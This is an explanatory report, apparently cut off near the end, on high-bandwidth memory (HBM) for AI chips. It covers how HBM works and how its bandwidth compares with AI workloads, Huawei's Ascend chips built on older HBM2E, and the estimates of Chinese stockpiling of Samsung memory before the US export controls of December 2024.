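# Stockpiling of HBM2 and HBM3 memory and the export controls meant to stop it

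## What high-bandwidth memory is and how its export is controlled

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips connected to a processor by a very wide, very short link. It sits beside the processor in nearly every advanced AI chip, and Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. In 2024 Chinese firms, especially Huawei, bought what analysts estimate were millions of stacks of the older generations (HBM2, HBM2E and HBM3). That December the US government restricted the sale of HBM to China, and Huawei has since built AI chips with the memory it had stockpiled.

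### The parts of an AI chip

People in the industry use "chip" to mean either a single piece of silicon, which engineers call a die, or the complete packaged device that a customer buys. Inside the package of an AI chip, the logic die does the arithmetic. The HBM stores the data it needs, chiefly the numbers that make up an AI model, and moves that data into and out of the logic die. Both sit on an interposer, which does no computing but carries thousands of tiny wires between them. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI and computing, describes the interposer as usually a passive silicon die with dense copper wiring.

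Manufacturers can make a single logic die no larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power in one package place several dies side by side. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, combined two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM in its Blackwell processor.

The memory matters because a logic die can only work on data that has reached it. Bandwidth is the amount of data a memory can deliver per second, measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s) or terabytes per second (TB/s, a thousand times as much). If it is too low, the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from a Washington research institute, argues that no company can afford to leave its processors idle for most of the day when each AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and a large data centre may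 hold 100,000 of them. Chip designers spend heavily to avoid this. Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, has estimated that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

### How manufacturers build a stack

The dies in an HBM stack are DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the same basic type of memory that laptops and phones use as working memory. The hard part is stacking them, which first requires grinding each die very thin. For the tallest version of its first HBM3, SK Hynix ground the dies to about 30 micrometres, a third of the thickness of a sheet of A4 paper, and stacked twelve of them (TechPowerUp, 2021).

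The dies are also connected vertically by through-silicon vias, conducting columns that carry data, commands and power between the layers. To make them, manufacturers open thousands of fine holes in each die and run a column through the whole thickness of the silicon. Samsung (2020) reported that each die in its HBM2E had more than 5,600 of these holes, and that more than 40,000 microscopic bumps joined the layers of the stack. The stack had eight dies on top of a buffer chip. Each die held 16 gigabits, so the stack held 128 gigabits, or 16 gigabytes (GB) at eight bits to the byte.

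The stacking saves space, since eight or twelve dies take up little more room on the package than one. The bandwidth comes from the width of the connection. The calculation is short: multiply the number of data lines by the speed of each line in gigabits per second, then divide by eight to turn bits into bytes. SK hynix (2020) did this sum for its own HBM2E, which had 1,024 data lines running at 3.6 gigabits per second each:

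1,024 × 3.6 ÷ 8 = 460.8 GB/s

An ordinary DDR memory module, the kind used in desktop computers, has 64 data lines. At the same speed per line as an HBM stack, it would deliver 28.8 GB/s, one sixteenth of the stack's bandwidth. HBM is fast mostly because it uses so many lines at once, so no single line has to be especially fast.

The wiring on a circuit board is too coarse to fit another thousand lines between an ordinary memory module and a processor, and the distances are longer. The interposer solves both problems, but manufacturers must join the HBM stacks to the logic die when they package the chip. A customer cannot add HBM to a finished processor later, as one might add memory to a desktop computer. HBM therefore crosses borders either as loose stacks on their way to a packaging plant or inside finished AI chips. Governments can control the two forms separately, and before December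 2024 the United States largely did.

### The generations of HBM

JEDEC, which sets standards for the microelectronics industry, publishes a specification for each main generation of HBM. Its standard for the HBM2 period, announced in January 2016, provided for 1,024 data lines and up to 256 GB/s per stack (JEDEC, 2016). For the next eight years, most of the improvement came from running the same number of lines faster. The HBM3 standard of January 2022 raised the speed to 6.4 gigabits per second per line, or 819 GB/s per stack according to JEDEC. Nvidia's H100 processor used HBM3 in stacks of eight dies and 16 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Hynix Kicks Off HBM3 Mass Production, Ships to Nvidia*.

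HBM3E increased the speed of each data line again. Micron began volume production of a 24 GB version for Nvidia's H200 in February 2024 (Micron, 2024). *Micron Kicks Off Production of HBM3E Memory* (Shilov, 2024) gives its peak bandwidth as over 1.2 TB/s. The HBM4 standard, which JEDEC released in April 2025, doubled the width of the interface to 2,048 lines, for a total bandwidth of up to 2 TB/s.

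Makers often run their products faster than the standard requires. Samsung began mass-producing HBM4 in February 2026 at 11.7 gigabits per second per line, or about 3 TB/s over 2,048 lines (Samsung, 2026). Capacity also varies, because makers can choose how many dies to stack. SK Hynix shipped samples of twelve-die HBM4 in March 2025 (James, 2025). With 24-gigabit dies, the smaller of the two sizes in the standard, a twelve-die stack holds 36 GB.

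The years in the table are those in which each generation came to market.

| Generation | Year | Bandwidth per stack | Usual capacity per stack | A chip designed for it | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 256 GB/s | 8 GB | Nvidia V100 | JEDEC, CSIS |
| HBM2E | 2020 | 410 to 460 GB/s | 16 GB | Huawei Ascend 910C | Samsung, SK hynix, Epoch AI |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 GB/s | 16 GB | Nvidia H100 | JEDEC, Tom's Hardware |
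| HBM3E | 2024 | about 1.2 TB/s | 24 GB | Nvidia H200 | Micron, Shilov |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2 TB/s in the standard, about 3 TB/s from Samsung | 36 GB | Nvidia Rubin | JEDEC, Samsung |

A stack of HBM2E from 2020 has about a third of the bandwidth of an HBM3E stack and well under a quarter of that of an HBM4 stack. A designer can make up some of the difference by using more stacks. Eight of Samsung's HBM2E stacks supply 128 GB and about 3.3 TB/s, which is close to the memory that Epoch AI lists for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip of 2025. But each such chip uses a lot of memory, and the number of stacks a company can obtain limits how many AI chips it can finish.

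### Who makes HBM and who buys it

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together control around 90 percent of the market for all kinds of DRAM, The Wire China reported in 2026. The largest Chinese maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), has about 5 percent. The three companies have had even less competition in HBM, since CXMT was making too little of it at the start of 2026 to support hundreds of thousands of Huawei's AI chips, according to Epoch AI.

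HBM has almost as few major buyers as suppliers. Four American companies, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, consumed 92 percent of the world's HBM in 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by The Wire China. All other buyers, including Chinese chip designers, shared the remaining 8 percent. Demand had grown by 150 percent in 2023 and by more than 200 percent in 2024. CSIS reported that when the United States tightened its export controls in December 2024, Huawei was still getting its HBM from the same three suppliers as everyone else, mostly from Samsung.

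### How US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Each entry on its control list describes a type of product in technical terms, and a company must apply for a licence before sending that product to a country the entry covers. BIS can announce in advance how it will treat applications. For advanced AI chips going to China it applies a presumption of denial, which in practice works as a ban because BIS will refuse unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. The controls on AI chips also apply when a company headquartered in China orders through a subsidiary abroad, for example in Vietnam.

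Besides controlling goods through the control list, BIS restricts sales to particular companies and organisations by naming them on the Entity List. A seller needs a licence to supply a listed company with many products that it could sell to other customers in the same country without one.

The United States claims authority over HBM sales even when Samsung makes the memory in South Korea and sells it to a buyer in Shenzhen. It does so through its foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools, even if they contain no American parts. CSIS explains that the rule can cover HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix because both companies use American manufacturing equipment to make all of their chips. Both have good reason to comply, because they need that equipment, the biggest buyers of HBM are American, and they face serious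 legal and financial risk if BIS catches them breaking the rules. A Chinese company inside China has much less to lose, so the US government relies on sellers to make the controls work. BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so enforcement depends heavily on how carefully sellers check their customers.

The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, from making Huawei-designed chips. Its justification was that TSMC relied heavily on American equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale of advanced AI processors, and the equipment for making them, to China as a whole. It tightened those rules in October 2023.

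Neither rule restricted HBM in the same way. A Chinese company could not buy an Nvidia H100 without a licence, but it could generally buy the type of memory used in one, unless the company was on the Entity List or the purchase was covered by some narrower controls on particular uses. CSIS judged that those controls had no strategically significant effect on the HBM trade, and that Chinese firms could acquire "massive volumes" of the memory.

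The listing of Huawei was a weaker barrier than it looks, because a restriction on a named customer works only if the seller knows who the customer is. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei and other Chinese firms had set up networks of shell companies and partner firms to deceive exporters and keep acquiring American equipment and components. Those accounts concern American goods in general and do not establish how any particular shipment of HBM reached Huawei. A control on the product itself, whoever the buyer is, would be harder to evade through such networks.

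BIS created such a control in December 2024, when it added HBM sold as a separate item to the control list under entry 3A090.c. By then Chinese firms had spent much of the year buying HBM. How much of it did they acquire before the sales stopped? Did it make a real difference to the number of AI chips China could build? And can a government write export rules that prevent such stockpiling when buyers can often anticipate them?

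## Why older memory remained useful for training and running AI models

When Chinese firms were buying HBM2E in bulk in 2024, Nvidia was already moving to the much faster HBM3E. The older memory was still worth buying because many AI tasks do a lot of arithmetic on each byte they read, so slower memory can supply data fast enough. Designers can also put more stacks around each processor to compensate for the slower speed. Both advantages are larger for training models than for running them.

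### Arithmetic intensity and the balance point

Two ratios determine whether memory bandwidth limits a chip's speed on a task. The task's arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations the chip performs for every byte it moves to or from memory. The chip's balance point is its peak operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth. When the intensity is below the balance point, the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data. Faster memory would not speed up a task above the balance point, because arithmetic is then the slower part. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), a paper on running language models on ordinary computer processors, gives the example of a processor that performs 1 trillion operations per second and reads 50 GB/s. Its balance point is 20 operations per byte, so bandwidth limits every task below that figure.

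Engineers call this comparison the roofline model. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, write it as a single formula:

attainable speed = the smaller of P and B × I

A chip's attainable speed is the smaller of P and B × I, where P is its peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth and I is the task's intensity, meaning the number of operations per byte of data moved. At low intensity, B × I is smaller, so doubling the bandwidth doubles the speed.

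The table below gives the balance point of three chips. The specifications of Nvidia's A100 and H100 come from *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on matrix arithmetic on Huawei's processors. For Huawei's Ascend 910C, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) gives the speed of a 384-chip system as 300,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 781 trillion per chip. According to Epoch AI, the 910C has twice the bandwidth of the later Ascend 950PR, which works out at 3.2 TB/s. The last column shows the bandwidth each chip would need to run at full speed on a task with an intensity of 250.

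| Chip | Memory | Peak speed, 16-bit (trillion operations per second) | Bandwidth | Balance point (operations per byte) | Bandwidth needed at an intensity of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | HBM2E | 312 | 2.04 TB/s | 153 | 1.25 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | HBM2E | 781 | 3.2 TB/s | 244 | 3.12 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | HBM3 | 989 | 3.35 TB/s | 295 | 3.96 TB/s |

The A100 has far more bandwidth than it needs for this task, and the 910C has just enough. The H100 has the fastest memory of the three, but it would reach only about 85 percent of its peak speed because its processor works through data faster than the memory can supply it. Bandwidth can therefore limit an operation on one chip while arithmetic limits the same operation on another. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a paper on simulating language-model workloads, gives this as one reason why performance is hard to predict from one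 generation of chips to the next.

The figure for the 910C is an outside estimate, but it agrees with Huawei's own numbers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Huawei and the AI company SiliconFlow, reports results that imply about 1,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Chips of this type usually run 16-bit arithmetic at half that rate, which would put the balance point at about 235 instead of 244.

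Nvidia has increased processor speed much faster than memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit speed of its data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. At those rates, the ratio of processing speed to bandwidth doubles about every two and a half years. Huawei cannot use the newest manufacturing processes, so its processors are slower and pair better with old memory than Nvidia's latest processors do. In this respect, US controls on processors and manufacturing equipment made older HBM a better fit for China's chips.

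### Why training needs less bandwidth than generation

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and it handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To process one token, a chip performs two operations per weight: it multiplies the weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, so the intensity, in operations per byte, is roughly the number of tokens the chip processes each time it reads the weights. It is one if the chip reads the weights for a single token, and about 1,000 if it uses them for 1,000 tokens before reading them again.

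This approximation leaves out the inputs and outputs, which also pass through memory. For M tokens and a matrix of K by N weights, the full expression is:

I = 2MKN ÷ 2(KN + MK + MN) = MKN ÷ (KN + MK + MN)

The numerator is the number of operations, and the three terms in the denominator stand for the weights, the inputs and the outputs. When M is much smaller than K and N, the result is close to M.

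During training the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens together. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes how Huawei trained a model with 135 billion parameters (in practice, weights) on batches of up to 2,048 sequences of about 4,000 tokens each, or some 8 million tokens for every update of the weights. The engineers divided the work among 8,192 chips, but even a chip that handled one sequence of 4,096 tokens at a time would have enough arithmetic to keep it busy. The matrices that hold most of the model's weights measure 12,288 by 28,672, for which the formula gives about 2,800 operations per byte, or eleven times the 910C's balance point. Dividing such a matrix among eight chips reduces the figure to about 1,650.

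The formula assumes that the chip moves each number only once, but real chips sometimes move a number more than once. Zuo and colleagues ran large multiplications of 8-bit numbers on one of the 910C's two logic dies and reached 77 to 83 percent of its peak arithmetic speed. Even with any repeated moves, the die used only 195 to 327 GB/s of memory bandwidth, at most about a fifth of its share of the chip's total. Faster memory would have gained Huawei very little for this kind of work.

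Running a trained model, called inference, has two stages. In the prefill stage, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, so the intensity is high, as in training. In the decode stage, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. With a single user, the chip has to read all of the weights to produce each token, so the intensity is about 1 and a 910C runs at less than half a percent of its peak speed.

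A model with 30 billion parameters has 60 GB of 16-bit weights, which a chip must read once for each token it generates for a single user. This takes about 19 milliseconds on the 910C, which has a bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s, and 12.5 milliseconds on Nvidia's H200, which uses HBM3E and has a bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s. One user would therefore get at most 53 tokens per second from the 910C and 80 from the H200. The arithmetic for one token takes the 910C less than a tenth of a millisecond, so a faster processor would make no noticeable difference.

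A company that serves many users at once can use each read of the model's weights for all of them. With 100 users, the 910C still reads the weights in 19 milliseconds, but it produces 100 tokens in that time, and the arithmetic takes about 8 milliseconds. At around 244 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Older memory is therefore least efficient when a chip has few users or when each user wants a very fast reply.

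The example leaves out communication between chips and the model's stored record of each conversation, which the chip must also read for every token. It also assumes that the chip achieves its full bandwidth. In a test of one memory-intensive operation, Zuo and colleagues got 84 percent of peak bandwidth on a 910C die, compared with 90 percent for DeepSeek's software on an Nvidia H800. Other simplifications overstate the reading time. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers would halve it, and many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token.

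### Eight stacks of HBM2E in one chip

The 910C makes up for slow memory with eight 16 GB stacks of HBM2E. Together they hold 128 GB and supply 3.2 TB/s, or about 400 GB/s each. The common 80 GB H100 gets slightly more total bandwidth from five stacks of HBM3, at about 670 GB/s each. Those stacks also hold 16 GB each, so the 910C has 60 percent more capacity.

The extra memory capacity is useful in its own right. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), a paper critical of export controls on hardware, argues that memory capacity is the main limit on training large models and can matter more than having many fast processor cores. A model that does not fit on one chip has to be split across several, which then spend time exchanging data. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 3.2 TB. The weights alone would fill the memory of 25 Ascend 910Cs or 40 H100s.

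The most direct drawback of using more stacks of older memory is the space they take up. HBM has to sit right beside the logic dies, and if stacks of both generations take up about the same area, eight occupy 60 percent more of the package than five. Epoch AI puts each of the 910C's two logic dies at about 665 square millimetres, so the package must hold about 1,330 square millimetres of logic as well as the memory. Larger packages are harder to assemble because more things can fail, and each failure wastes more expensive parts.

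Huawei also needs many more chips to match an Nvidia system. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell processors. Patel and colleagues estimate that the Huawei system has almost twice the arithmetic speed, 2.1 times the memory bandwidth and more than 3.6 times the memory capacity. The Huawei system uses 4.1 times the power, or 1.9 times as much for each TB/s of bandwidth. Older memory accounts for only part of that difference, because the system also has less efficient processors and 6,912 optical transceivers to connect them. Patel and colleagues consider the extra power use acceptable in China, where electricity is plentiful and chips are scarce.

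Needing more stacks is a more serious drawback for a company that cannot easily buy them. A CloudMatrix 384 contains 3,072 stacks of HBM, and the Nvidia system contains 576. Huawei uses more than five times as many stacks to get about twice the bandwidth.

### Models that developers trained on older memory

Developers have trained many models on chips with HBM2 or HBM2E. One Chinese example is HunyuanDiT, an image generator that Tencent released in May 2024, before the ban on HBM sales. Gupta and colleagues found that its public code repository listed Nvidia's A100 and V100 as the hardware used for its experiments. The V100 uses HBM2.

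Huawei's chips are the more relevant cases because the stockpiled memory went into them. All the Ascend chips that Huawei sold for training in 2024 and 2025 used older-generation HBM. The Pangu team reported that it trained Pangu Ultra on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 of these chips, with utilisation above 50 percent of their peak arithmetic speed. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by the same team, describes a much larger model with 718 billion parameters, trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30 percent utilisation. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its weights into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them.

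The team's account suggests that something other than slow memory caused the lower figure. Its first attempt, on about 4,000 chips, had achieved 18.9 percent. The engineers named three bottlenecks: communication between chips, a shortage of memory space, and an uneven division of work among the model's experts. They raised the figure to 30 percent by changing the software, without changing the memory. Their simulations also indicated that arithmetic usually limited training, while memory access limited inference.

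Limited memory capacity did add some overhead. The engineers had the chips recalculate some intermediate results instead of storing them, and temporarily moved others to the host computer's memory. Huawei's smaller Pangu Pro MoE model did not need these measures, according to *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025). Capacity is also the limitation that designers can most easily overcome by adding more stacks of older memory.

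Other Chinese developers have since reported similar results. Zhipu, an AI company in Beijing, announced in January 2026 that it had trained its image model GLM-Image entirely on Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers. ZDNet Korea (2026) described Zhipu as the first major Chinese AI company to announce this for an advanced model that handles both text and images. In June, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) listed five models trained on Chinese chips of various makes and reported that a growing number of laboratories were experimenting with moving the earlier phases of training to domestic hardware.

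The largest model in these reports is DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters. A Huawei-led team said it had post-trained the model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, attributed the details to the Shenzhen government. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and it usually takes much less computing than that earlier stage. The result is evidence that a cluster with older memory can hold and adjust a very large model, but it does not establish that the same cluster could have trained the model from scratch. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, noted that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training, which is more complex.

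China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, released Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. In November 2026, *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the company had pretrained the model on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs using Huawei's own software framework. *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that the developers redesigned the model's architecture to suit the 910C. A developer with free access to Nvidia's chips would have had no reason to do that work.

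All of these accounts rest on claims by the developers, by Huawei, which sells the chips, or by the government of the city where Huawei is based. Outsiders can download a released model and test its performance, but they cannot tell from the weights which hardware it was trained on. Training code is better evidence. Gupta and colleagues could tell that Tencent had used Nvidia chips partly because its scripts called a communication library that works only on Nvidia hardware. The claim that Ascend chips can train large models is still credible, since several organisations have reported it and it agrees with the calculations above, but the exact utilisation figures are less certain.

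The best-known failure to train a model on Huawei's chips was DeepSeek's. After the company released R1 in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips for the successor, R2. The *Financial Times*, citing three sources, reported that persistent technical problems led DeepSeek to train on Nvidia chips and use Huawei's for inference, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team never completed a successful training run on Ascend, as The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* also reports.

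SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that analysts and researchers faulted the Ascend chips for poor stability, slower connections between chips, and software inferior to Nvidia's. It did not list memory among the weaknesses. DeepSeek also had more success running models on the Ascend chips than training them, the reverse of what one would expect if low memory bandwidth had been the main problem. Epoch AI also stresses that Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's, and notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

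### Where older memory falls short

Chips with older memory can also serve AI models to users on a large scale. Huawei said in September 2026 that more than 1,000 large systems built from the 910C were in operation, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). In tests by Zuo and colleagues, each 910C, which uses HBM2E, generated 1,943 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1, with less than 50 milliseconds between a user's tokens. That was close to DeepSeek's own results on Nvidia H800s, which use HBM3. DeepSeek had reported an average of 1,850 tokens per second per chip for its own service and 2,325 in a separate test with larger batches. Huawei's result depended partly on a technique that guesses an extra token in advance, and the engineers assumed that 70 percent of the guesses would be correct.

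When users needed faster replies, with a delay under 15 milliseconds, the engineers had to cut the number of simultaneous requests per chip from 96 to 8, and output fell to 538 tokens per second. Memory is not the only cause, because fixed delays and communication between chips also contribute. But each read of the weights yields the fewest tokens when batches are small, and a chip with slow memory is less able to avoid small batches.

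Long conversations and documents are harder still. To avoid recalculating everything it has already processed, a language model keeps a record of the earlier tokens, which engineers call the key-value cache. It grows with every token, and the chip has to read it again for each new one. Patel and Singh give its size for 16-bit numbers as:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × size of each head × tokens × 2

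The key-value heads are the parts of each layer that store this record. The first 2 is for the two sets of numbers in the record (keys and values), and the last 2 is for the two bytes each number takes up. For LLaMA-3 8B, a small model from Meta with 16 GB of weights, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 0.54 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB at about 128,000. The original model could not handle the longer text, but the calculation shows how the cache would grow.

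A 910C's 128 GB of memory could hold the weights and about 208 of the shorter conversations, but only six of the longer ones. Reading nearly all of that memory takes a little under 40 milliseconds in both cases, so the chip would generate about 5,200 tokens per second for the short conversations and about 160 for the long ones. Serving more users at once reduces the weight data read per token but not the cache data, because each user has a separate cache. Patel and Singh conclude that bandwidth limits this part of the work at any batch size.

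Nvidia's B300 and Rubin processors, which use newer memory, have 8 TB/s and 22 TB/s of bandwidth, according to Epoch AI, so they can read data 2.5 and almost 7 times as fast as the 910C. Model designers can reduce the gap by making the cache smaller. DeepSeek developed a method that compresses it by up to 93 percent, and the Pangu team adopted this method for its 718-billion-parameter model. The method requires more arithmetic, but the engineers found that this suited Ascend chips, which have a lot of arithmetic speed relative to their bandwidth.

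Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches to use a chip fully. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so an average expert receives one token in 32. A batch of 320 tokens, which would keep a 910C busy with an ordinary model, provides only ten tokens per expert. To solve this, Zuo and colleagues spread the experts over 320 logic dies and pooled the requests of all 160 chips. At 96 requests per chip, each expert received about 480 tokens at a time. This makes good use of slow memory, but it needs a very fast network and 1,280 stacks of HBM to serve a single model.

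Reinforcement learning has also made bandwidth more important in training. A model generates many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Generating the answers is decoding, which has the same low arithmetic intensity here as when serving users. Long reasoning slows this step because the caches grow and the chip is left with a small batch while the last answers finish. As generation takes up more of a training run, the developer benefits less from the high arithmetic intensity of large batches.

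Huawei's later designs divide tasks the same way. Huawei gave the Ascend 950PR, intended for prefill, slower non-HBM memory and reserved its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is meant for work that needs more bandwidth.

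## Buying ahead of the controls in 2024

Chinese companies had most of 2024 to stockpile HBM before the US government stopped the sales. They increased their purchases early in the year, the press reported in late July that restrictions were coming, and the rule came out on 2 December with a compliance date of 31 December. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the last month. Several sources confirm the dates, but the quantities are much less certain. The figure of 7 million stacks in a month is hard to reconcile with Samsung's results and South Korea's trade data.

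### The sequence of events

The earliest sign of preparation came in February 2024, when CXMT began acquiring tools to make its own HBM, according to reports cited by CSIS. American commentators had suggested shortly before that HBM was a logical next target for controls. Chinese purchases of finished memory also rose from early in the year. The US government had not yet announced any HBM controls, so the buyers were guessing, but the 2022 and 2023 controls on AI chips made it a fairly safe guess.

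By the end of July, Taipei Times had reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the United States might act as soon as August to keep Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung from supplying HBM to Chinese firms. Reuters reported at about the same time that an export-control package due in August would limit access to HBM, according to Li (2024). On 6 August, Reuters reported that Chinese firms were already stockpiling it. The package did not appear until December, so companies that had hurried to buy before an August deadline had almost four more months to buy.

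The new rules took effect on 2 December, but some parts had later compliance dates (Holland & Knight, 2024). *Commerce significantly expands controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items* (Morgan Lewis, 2024) gives 31 December as the compliance date for the HBM controls. For 29 days, exporters knew which memory the rule would cover and could still ship it without the new licence.

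Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, estimate that the US government signalled the controls for nine months before announcing them. They acknowledge that a government that acts faster loses some support from its allies. CSIS says stockpiling reduces the harm to American sellers, but considers the delay one of the greatest weaknesses of US policy. Washington had updated its semiconductor controls only about once a year, while Chinese companies were willing to make large, expensive bets at short notice.

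### What Reuters' sources said

*Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024), a Reuters report of 6 August, is the best evidence from the period itself. It relied on three unnamed sources, who identified Huawei, the search company Baidu and some start-ups as buyers. Tencent and satellite manufacturers were also buying HBM, so some of the memory may have had uses other than AI chips. One source said that Haawking, a chip design start-up, had recently placed an order with Samsung. Samsung and SK Hynix declined to comment, and the other companies did not respond.

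The buyers mostly wanted HBM2E, and according to one source, Huawei was using Samsung's version in its Ascend chips. The three sources found it hard to estimate the size or value of China's stockpile, but one of them said that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

Accounts from December gave a lower share. Wang's *Export Controls and HBM*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, put China at 20 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue for 2024, and ChannelNews' *Samsung Unaffected By US Curbs On Chip Exports* reported about the same. Both appeared before the year's results were known, so they probably do not reflect any rush in the final weeks. South Korea's trade ministry said that Samsung exported some lower-specification HBM to China but that the amount was small relative to sales, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM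 from China*. These statements can all be true, because a fifth of Samsung's HBM revenue was a small part of its total sales.

### Why Samsung sold more to China than its rivals

Samsung's two competitors had little reason to sell to China. Reuters' sources said Micron had refrained from selling HBM there since 2023. SK Hynix was concentrating on newer products for customers such as Nvidia, and had announced its HBM was sold out for 2024 and almost sold out for 2025. Nori Chiou, an investment director in Singapore, told Reuters that Chinese demand for Samsung's HBM was high because American AI companies had already booked the other makers' capacity.

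Samsung had memory to sell because it was struggling to win Nvidia's business. According to Bloomberg, it did not pass Nvidia's test for an eight-layer version of HBM3E until December 2024. The Korea Times' *Samsung earnings sink amid slow transition to AI chips* (2025) noted that this version was less advanced than the twelve-layer one. Wang mentions an earlier mistake, Samsung's decision in 2019 to dissolve its HBM team because it saw little potential in the market.

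Patel and colleagues also attribute Samsung's sales in China to its failure to enter the supply chain for Western AI chips. They add that Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei, which was on the Entity List. Wang reports that Huawei's latest Ascend chips used HBM from both Samsung and SK Hynix.

### The estimate of 13 million stacks

SemiAnalysis first published its total in April 2025, when Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks before any ban on HBM and that Samsung had been the largest supplier. The September article attributed 11.4 million stacks to Samsung, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the compliance date. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

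| Source of the memory | Stacks | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, before the announcement | 4.4 million | 34 percent |
| Samsung, between announcement and compliance date | 7 million | 54 percent |
| Other suppliers and methods of shipment | 1.6 million | 12 percent |
| Total | 13 million | 100 percent |

Patel and colleagues do not explain whether these numbers come from customs records, company contacts, a model of the supply chain or something else. The source listed on their charts is mostly SemiAnalysis itself. They also argue strongly for strict enforcement of the HBM controls. The estimate may still be right, but outsiders cannot check it directly.

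News outlets have often repeated the figures without adding independent evidence. The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025) and The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory* both cite SemiAnalysis. The often-quoted figure of 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs that the stockpile could supply is 13 million stacks divided by the eight in each chip, so it isn't independent evidence either.

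Published accounts also disagree about how long the stockpile took to build. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues placed the 7 million stacks in the one-month gap, but wrote a few sentences later that Samsung had exported as much as possible "in that one quarter". Grunewald and Akula say that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung during the nine months of signals, and that Chinese firms bought another 7 million in the last month. Their total is also 13 million, but they attribute all of it to Samsung, while SemiAnalysis attributes 1.6 million stacks to other suppliers and methods.

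Wang reports that Chinese AI chips accounted for an estimated 1 percent or so of the world's HBM consumption in 2024, which seems to contradict all of these figures. Part of the explanation may be that companies building a stockpile buy far more than they use. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024. Even at eight stacks each, these chips would have used about 4 million stacks, leaving 9 million of the 13 million for other chipmakers or for storage.

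### Testing the 7 million figure

One way to test the December estimate is to work out what the memory would have cost. If each stack held 16 GB and the price was $15 per GB, which is an assumption, Samsung's sales would have been:

7,000,000 × 16 × $15 = $1.68 billion

Grunewald and Akula say the 7 million stacks were likely worth over $1 billion, which works out to at least about $9 per GB. A sum that large should be visible in the seller's accounts, and perhaps in those of the exporting country.

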